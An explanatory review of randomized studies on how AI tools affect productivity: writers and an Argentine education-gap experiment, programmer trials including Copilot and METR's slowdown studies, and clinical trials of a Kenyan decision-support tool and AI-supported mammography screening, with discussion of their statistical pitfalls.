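Studies of workers in one occupation usually find that AI helps the weaker ones most. Noy and Zhang found this for writers, Dell'Acqua and colleagues for consultants, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues for support agents. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on people who differ more than colleagues in one firm usually do. In late 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults answered an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, using a report with text, a chart and a table. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

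Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated, which cut the gap to 0.14. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of two economics students who marked a tenth of the answers by hand without knowing who had used the assistant. The comparison matters because a third of the score was for writing, and an AI marker might favour AI prose.

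A simple model can explain why the gap shrinks. Let *H*, *A* and *T* again be the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the team, and let *w* be the weight of the AI's contribution in the final answer, between 0 and 1. Then

$$T = wA + (1-w)H, \qquad T - H = w(A - H)$$

If *w* is the same for everybody, people with the lowest *H* gain most, and the gap between any two people shrinks by the fraction *w*. The Argentine results would require a *w* of about 0.75. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the correlation between marks on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, which would correspond to a *w* of roughly two-thirds. In this model, weaker workers catch up without any special talent for using AI, because everybody hands in much the same text.

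The results from Argentina fit this account. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant scored well even if they put little effort into the task, and more educated participants used it somewhat more effectively. Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions. Less educated participants who had used it scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated participants who had not, but 0.20 lower than more educated participants who had used it.

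The choice of measure can also make weaker workers appear to gain the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, a writer who already scores 6 can gain only one more point, however much AI helps. Noy and Zhang found that people with low marks on the first task gained one or two points, while people with high marks kept their marks. AI therefore reduced inequality in quality, but both groups saved about ten minutes. A ceiling cannot fully explain this pattern. Cruces and colleagues designed their task to avoid one, and scores with AI remained spread out. On the shoe tasks, human graders gave AI users less than 6 out of 10 on average.

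A different problem affects the figures for consultants, which Cruces and colleagues report as a gain of about 43% for the bottom half and 17% for the top half. Dell'Acqua and colleagues sorted consultants by their score on a first, unaided task and measured how AI users' scores changed on the second. Some people land in the bottom half through bad luck and would do better next time without help. Across all three groups, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, so much of the gap between the halves would probably have closed without AI. Noy and Zhang avoid this problem by comparing weak writers who had ChatGPT with equally weak writers who didn't.

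At Procter & Gamble, employees who regularly developed new products scored almost the same as those who did not when they worked alone without AI. With AI, the first group gained 0.43 standard deviations and the second 0.32, a difference well within the margin of error.

Some experiments contradict the claim that AI helps weaker performers most. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained, while those who had been doing badly lost. In a debating competition that Roldan studied, the stronger debaters gained more. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) lists studies on both sides and says that the pattern depends on the tool.

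In the model, AI can widen the gap between weak and strong workers if *w* differs between them. Suppose a weak worker scores 4 alone, a strong one 6, and the AI 8. If both have a *w* of 0.75, they reach 7 and 7.5. But if the weak worker has a *w* of only 0.25, they reach 5 and 7.5, and the gap grows from 2 points to 2.5. This is more likely when people can't simply hand in the AI's answer. An entrepreneur, for example, has to judge which advice suits the business and then carry it out. The model also predicts that people who are better than the AI will do worse if they rely on it. Choi and Schwarcz saw this in law exams, where AI helped the weakest students a lot and lowered the scores of the best.

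Skill at using AI may matter more than skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students spent three days teaching themselves about language models, using either the free version of ChatGPT or other resources, and then took an exam. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from ChatGPT. Students who were good at prompting it and checking its answers gained a lot, while the others gained little or did worse. Brosch and colleagues likewise found generally larger gains among apprentices with above-average AI literacy, and no consistent difference by earlier schooling. But both studies used participants' ratings of their own AI skills, which may partly reflect confidence or general ability.

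The prompting course at BCG gives a cleaner test of training because participants were randomly assigned to it. The course raised the gain in quality on the shoe tasks from 30% to 34% but did not improve accuracy on the brand problem.

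## Randomized trials with programmers

Code is easier to check than a press release or a product idea because it can be tested, and software projects keep dated records of every change. Even so, randomized trials with programmers disagree about whether AI saves time. Results range from 56% less time with a 2022 autocomplete tool to 19% more with early-2025 tools. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools would produce a different result, but by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

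### One small program, written against the clock

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked each to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's request for a web page. A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex model and suggested code as they typed. The others could search the web and consult Stack Overflow as usual, which makes the comparison fairer than in the German apprentice study, whose control group had no internet access.

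The clock stopped once a program passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could see in advance. People who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, or 55.8% less time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. All four people who needed more than 300 minutes were in the control group, but the result holds without them.

The set-up favoured a large gain. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, with nothing extra for easy-to-maintain code. Nobody had to fit the program into existing software. Becker and colleagues also point out that language models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training. On the other hand, only 35 people in each group finished (78% of those with Copilot and 70% of those without). If Copilot helped some slower programmers to finish, including their times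 would make the measured saving too small.

Code written quickly might also be harder to change later. Borg (2025) describes an experiment on this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional programmers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI, and new participants then developed the resulting code further without AI. The new participants' speed and code quality did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it, so there was no sign that using AI had made the code harder to change, at least in the short run.

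### A tool that many programmers ignored

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three field experiments with Copilot from 2022 and 2023. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run them to decide how widely to adopt the tool. Across 4,867 programmers, using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests per week by 26%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates are 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero.

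These figures are not simple comparisons between people who had access and people who didn't, because many programmers with access never used Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but in April the company gave the control group access too. A comparison of everyone invited with everyone not invited therefore mostly compares non-users with non-users. Cui and colleagues correct for this by using the random invitation as what economists call an instrument. In its simplest form, the correction is a division:

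$$\text{effect of using Copilot} = \frac{\text{effect of being invited}}{\text{difference in take-up}}$$

Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, programmers invited to use Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests than those who weren't. Cui and colleagues estimate from this that using Copilot raised output by 22%, which implies that the difference in take-up between the two groups averaged only about 18 percentage points. Both numbers are legitimate measures of uplift, but a manager deciding whether to offer Copilot as an option would want the 3.9%, while a programmer deciding whether to use it would want something closer to the 22%.

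The division multiplies both the effect and its standard error, which grows from about 4 percentage points to 22. Neither estimate for those weeks is distinguishable from zero. The headline estimate of 26% is more precise because it gives more weight to weeks with a large difference in take-up, and because it includes weeks after the control group gained access, when fewer of its members had started using Copilot.

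The correction also assumes that an invitation changes output only by getting people to use the tool. The result applies only to people who used the tool because they were invited, and they may not be typical. Cui and colleagues suggest they could include "junior developers who still read all incoming emails", who might gain more than senior developers. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by an estimated 39% among newer employees and 13% among longer-serving ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

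Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without using the random assignment, by following people before and after they adopted it. This method gave 8% at Microsoft, where the experimental estimate was 27%, and 53% at Accenture, where the experimental estimate was 18%. The experimental estimates are too noisy to show exactly how wrong the before-and-after estimates are.

A second experiment at Accenture ended early when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Nobody had recorded who used Copilot, but under a cautious guess about usage, pull requests fell by an estimated 39%, with a standard error almost as large. Including that experiment lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

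### Experienced programmers on their own projects

METR's trial, which Becker and colleagues ran between February and June 2025, had only 16 participants, but their work was much harder. They were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

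Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything that would take more than two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. Programmers could use any AI tool, or none, on the tasks where it was allowed, and could still use a search engine on the rest. The finished code went through the project's normal review, and programmers reported how long they had worked on it, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for.

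Of the 246 completed tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but the programmers had predicted that those tasks would be slightly harder. Adjusting for their predictions reduces the slowdown to 19%, with an interval of 2% to 39%.

The programmers did not notice the slowdown. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The programmers misjudged AI's effect even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their predicted and actual times was about 0.6, both with AI and without it.

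Freelancers in the Copilot experiment, by contrast, underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% on average when the measured gain was 55.8%. People in the control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also estimated 35% on average. The two trials worded the question differently, but the average estimates afterwards were only 15 percentage points apart, while the measured effects were about 75 points apart. In both trials, people seem to have reported what they expected of AI in general, with little adjustment for their own experience.

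### Why AI might have slowed them down

The table converts the three results into the same units. For the companies, this assumes that programmers worked the same hours as before and spent all of them on pull requests.

| Trial | AI tool | Work | Change in time per task | Change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | One small new program | −56% | +126% |
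| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Ordinary company work | −21% | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Tasks on mature projects | +19% | −16% |

The difference between the two Copilot results can be explained by the fact that coding is only part of a programmer's job, as Cui and colleagues note. Suppose Copilot cuts coding time by 56% and has no effect on meetings, design or review. Output would then rise by 26% if coding took up 37% of the working week, which is believable.

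Time spent on other work can shrink the gain from faster coding to almost nothing, but it can't explain a slowdown like the one in the METR trial. Using AI in that trial must have taken up time as well as saving it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain their result. They found evidence that five contributed and six did not, and could not tell for the other ten. Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, checking and cleaning up AI output (about 9% of their time), and waiting for it (4%).

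Unreliable output is one of the five likely causes. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and a rejected change still took time to request and read. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. More than half of the programmers (56%) said they often had to make major changes even to the code they accepted.

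The researchers also had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves. The agents usually neglected documentation, tests or the project's style rules. The programmers in this trial had to meet those requirements, which a freelancer racing to pass 12 tests could have ignored.

The size of the projects probably made AI less reliable, and much of what matters in a ten-year-old project isn't written down. One programmer said the AI could not know that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case involving old data. The programmers' expertise also left less for AI to add. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks. Some found it very useful on unfamiliar ones, including a programmer who thought a first attempt at using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) would have taken three more hours without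 it.

The last likely cause of the slowdown is overconfidence in AI. Nobody had to use it, so programmers who realised it was wasting their time could have stopped. Their mistaken belief that it helped therefore partly explains the slowdown. However, some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, so they might reasonably have kept using it even if they knew it made tasks take longer.

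### Objections to the slowdown result

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the interval of 2% to 39% comes close to including no effect. The interval also covers only uncertainty about these programmers and this kind of task. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates the results if the effect of AI varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, the probability that AI slows people down on average is between 66% and 79%, and another trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The evidence for the five causes comes from surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between subsets of the tasks. Becker and colleagues call this evidence speculative and warn that the trial was too small to draw firm conclusions from the subsets.

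Another objection is that the programmers didn't know how to use the tools. Almost all had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) includes advice from a programmer named Anthony, who uses different models for different jobs, starts new chats often and limits the time spent on them. Such habits might have helped everyone. But people who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. That rules out a short learning period, but hundreds of hours of practice might still have helped.

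AI may also have led programmers to do more than the task required. On tasks with AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had predicted the task would take. If the extra lines were useful features or tests, the trial understates how much AI helped them. However, the programmers who said AI had made their tasks grow were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the extra work caused the slowdown.

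Imperfect take-up matters less here than in the company experiments. In the recordings the researchers checked, programmers used AI on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it and about 6% of the tasks that prohibited it. Dividing the 19% slowdown by this difference of 78 percentage points, using Cui and colleagues' method, gives a slowdown of about 24% on tasks where programmers actually used AI.

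The most important limit on the result is the setting. Becker and colleagues chose experts on mature projects because earlier trials had neglected them, and they warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or better models. The slowdown is best read as a finding about one kind of programmer using early 2025 tools. The finding about beliefs may well hold for longer, since it concerns people more than any particular model.

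### Why the late-2025 repeat settled little

METR began its second trial in August 2025, when programmers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs by themselves. Ten people from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and newer projects. They provided data on more than 800 tasks, each again randomly assigned to either allow or disallow AI.

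METR published the estimates in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and they overlap so much that it is unclear whether the two groups differed. If mature projects were the main reason for the earlier slowdown, the new group should have gained more, but its estimated gain was smaller.

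The trial had three times as many tasks as the first, but it was less informative than it should have been because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and these were probably the people who expected the most from it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks. One told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 by hand, in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI.

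An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can matter. Suppose a programmer has tasks that would take 40 hours without AI. The programmer submits 30 hours of these tasks to the trial, and AI cuts the time they take by 6%. The programmer withholds the other 10 hours of tasks, being unwilling to do them without AI, which cuts their time by half.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
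|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 30 | 28.2 | 6% |
| Withheld | 10 | 5.0 | 50% |
| All | 40 | 33.2 | 17% |

The trial would correctly report a 6% saving for the tasks it covered, but the programmer's overall saving would be 17%. If half of the workload were withheld from the trial, the overall saving would be 28%. A larger trial that left out the same tasks would estimate the 6% more precisely but still would not measure the overall saving.

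The error in the real estimates depends on how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks, which nobody measured. METR assumes it would have saved a lot, because the programmers expected it to. But in the first trial, programmers expected a saving and got a slowdown, so their expectations are weak evidence. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests that their expectations were at least partly informative this time. AI saved 6% of the time across all the tasks, 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. If AI also saved only 12% on the withheld quarter of the workload in the example, the overall saving would be 7.5%.

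TFD also makes a rough correction for selection, which gives a saving of about 20%. The correction is deliberately biased towards a high estimate and assumes that half of the tasks and programmers are missing. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who withheld some tasks, so the share of work they withheld could be much smaller.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks higher expectations of AI mainly caused the refusals, but lower pay gave people less reason to put up with working without AI. Because the pay changed at the same time as the tools, and the ten returning programmers chose to come back, the shift from 19% more time to 18% less is not a clean measure of how much AI improved.

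Selection continued after random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If programmers give up on the tasks that would take longest by hand, the average time for tasks finished without AI is too low, and the measured gain from AI shrinks.

Agents also made it hard to define how long a task takes. Suppose a programmer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then reviews the result for 10 minutes. The task took 20 minutes of the programmer's time but an hour from start to finish. If it would take 50 minutes by hand, AI cut the time by 60% by the first measure and raised it by 20% by the second. METR thought this affected the results less than selection did, but it makes the times unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

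From conversations with participants, METR still considers it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

### Later studies of coding agents

Much of the newer evidence on agents comes from studies that don't require people to work without them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares adopters and non-adopters at Microsoft without random assignment. METR has tried surveys, and its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates a time savings factor of about 1.5 to 13 on assisted tasks.

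Students may be easier to recruit than professionals for work without AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026) studied computer-science students working on two website projects and found that coding agents made them more productive but harmed their understanding of the code. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold for other people or tasks, and that it used imperfect automatic tools to score the code and write the questions. If the loss of understanding does occur more widely, it is a problem for anyone who has to review or repair an agent's code, and a trial that measured only speed would miss it.

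In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, METR returned to a fixed task, as in the Copilot experiment, but gave every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

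This design removes two of the problems that spoiled the previous trial. Nobody has to work without AI, and only hours of active human work count, so it doesn't matter what people do while an agent runs. But it measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not the gain over working without AI. Researchers could be 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 whether Opus 4.6 had doubled their speed or hardly changed it. The ratio also depends on the eight-hour limit. If people with Opus 4.6 had reached their final result after six hours and made no further progress, the true speedup would be closer to 1.4.

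## Clinical trials and diagnostic experiments

Most of the trials with programmers measured nothing beyond the finished task. Medical researchers can follow a decision through to the patient, although that takes longer and needs far more participants. In 2025 researchers in Kenya assessed both clinicians' work and patients' outcomes in two studies of the same AI tool. In one study, physicians looked for errors in clinicians' notes. The other, the trial described earlier, mainly counted the patients whose treatment had failed.

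### One tool, measured twice

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. In January 2025 Penda introduced the second version of AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. Each time the clinician completes a section, such as the diagnosis, the tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. Yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but does not have to follow.

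*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the decision support tool, AI Consult, to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, then read the notes from 5,666 of the visits. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits, and one treatment error in every 14.

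These figures imply that the panel found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those whose clinicians lacked the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

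Agweyu and colleagues began their trial four days after that study ended. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. The failure rates were similar, at 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Six family physicians also reviewed 2,000 sets of notes. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

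| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| AI model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, May 2025 release |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and feedback from March | None added |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
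| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Adjusted odds of failure 0.77 times as high (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Median length of visit | 16.4 minutes with AI, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |
| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The tool changed little between the two studies, but the effort to get clinicians to use it changed a lot. In February 2025, when clinicians had received training but no coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their response to red alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Korom and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and a management campaign,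 while Agweyu and colleagues measured the tool's effect under routine conditions.

The trial's control group may also have learned from the tool. Penda had a little over 100 clinical officers, so most of them probably took part in both studies. If the trial assigned them without regard to their earlier groups, about half of its control group had recently spent up to 11 weeks with AI Consult. During the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. Any habits they kept would make the tool look less useful in the trial.

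### How adjustment reverses the result

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it, so the raw odds of failure were about 1.08 times as high with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, they were 0.77 times as high. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the uneven spread of patients across clinics is a likely reason. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where most patients saw a clinician with the tool, that difference would make the tool look worse in the raw comparison.

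An invented example with two clinics gives the same overall rates as the trial:

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 250 (4.0%) | 18 of 600 (3.0%) |
| B | 10 of 750 (1.3%) | 4 of 400 (1.0%) |
| Both | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because 60% of patients in the AI group went to the riskier clinic, compared with 25% of the other patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic recovers the reduction by comparing patients within the same clinic.

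The adjusted figure is the better one to use because randomizing 103 clinicians leaves much larger imbalances than randomizing 9,000 patients would. In the first study, Penda avoided part of this problem by splitting the clinicians within each clinic. In the trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 separate confirmations because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. With only about two failures per clinician, the adjusted result is also sensitive to how the model treats differences between clinicians.

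Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, whereas the raw failure rates would give an 8% increase.

### Why better notes may not show up in patients' health

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a fall to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.7% would take roughly 140,000 patients, according to a standard formula and their own assumptions about clustering and dropouts. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000 for the number needed to detect a meaningful difference.

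Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Other benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, the cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and his treatment could have counted as a success in a trial.

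Patient reports can even make poor treatment look better. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The physicians on both panels could judge only what a clinician had written down, so a clinician who asked the right questions but did not record the answers would look careless. Notes were longer with the tool, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the first study. In the trial, more specific measures of care showed no clear improvement. Clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it. Among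 the adults they checked, they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% with the tool and 5.5% without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

The measured gain also depends on who judges the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes from the first study showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may favour notes written to satisfy another language model. The physicians' ratings were also imprecise, since two physicians rating the same notes agreed only modestly on whether there was an error.

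Clinicians probably did change some of what they did, though. In the trial, antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost 4 cents per patient to run.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Agweyu and colleagues had their six experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated about 92% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if they objected to the response every time a clinician followed the advice fully, they must also have objected to at least about 65% of the responses that followed it partly or not at all.

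This suggests that the benefit depended more on whether clinicians acted on the advice than on how good the advice was. In the first study, the alerts also matched the physicians' judgement fairly well. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the last diagnosis check was red and in 20% where it was green.

Clinicians sometimes had reasons to ignore an alert. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that she finds about half of the recommendations helpful, though few are wrong. One clinician in the first study kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. In early tests, alerts also sometimes appeared after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, which made the plan awkward to change. The experts who called most of the responses unjustified worked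 from records and had not met the patients.

### Replacing some second readings in breast screening

AI Consult added a check to a clinician's work, whereas in a much larger trial in Sweden, AI mostly replaced the second of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of this trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

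The software was version 1.7 of Transpara, an image-analysis program that scores each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Reading work fell by 44%. If reading work means the number of readings, about 88% of the examinations in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

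Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, and standard reading caught 73.8%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The comparison is more demanding than the one in Kenya because the control group had two experts instead of one. But the trial does not show what AI adds to a single radiologist or how well the software would perform alone.

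The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call AI-supported screening non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of the interval is an 18% increase, so the result narrowly met that standard.

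Press reports described the same ratio as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, repeats the 12% figure but adds that the reduction was not significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a trial of this size, that is about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the control group. AI-supported screening was probably not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but the data don't establish whether it was better.

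The gain in sensitivity looks more impressive than the result for interval cancers, and simple arithmetic shows why. Sensitivity is the number of cancers that screening detects, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, so

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%, \qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0 + 1.76} \approx 74.0\%$$

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from detecting more cancers at screening, and only a third from fewer interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women but prevented at most a few tenths of an interval cancer per 1,000 by the central estimate. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused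 harm. The European panel thinks the extra detections were a benefit, because most of those cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The measured rise in detection depended on when the researchers analyzed the data. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which detection was about 20% higher with AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In a later analysis, detection was 29% higher.

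Waiting for interval cancers also meant that the software was old by the time the results appeared in 2026. A newer version, 2.1, gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade may do little for the cancers that screening misses.

### Doctors using GPT-4 on written cases

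Written cases avoid the long wait for patient outcomes, and researchers can easily give the same cases to AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult cases in late 2023. The physicians listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and suggested next steps. Everyone could use Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

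The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have gained a lot by copying its answers. Either they got worse answers from it or they didn't use the good ones they got, and both explanations are plausible. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt for the AI-alone test, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once.

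Human clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients, ordered tests, and summarised the relevant findings, so the 92% does not mean that GPT-4 could have diagnosed the patients by itself.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), also by Goh's group, reports a trial on decisions about treatment and further testing. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through up to five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as physicians who used it.

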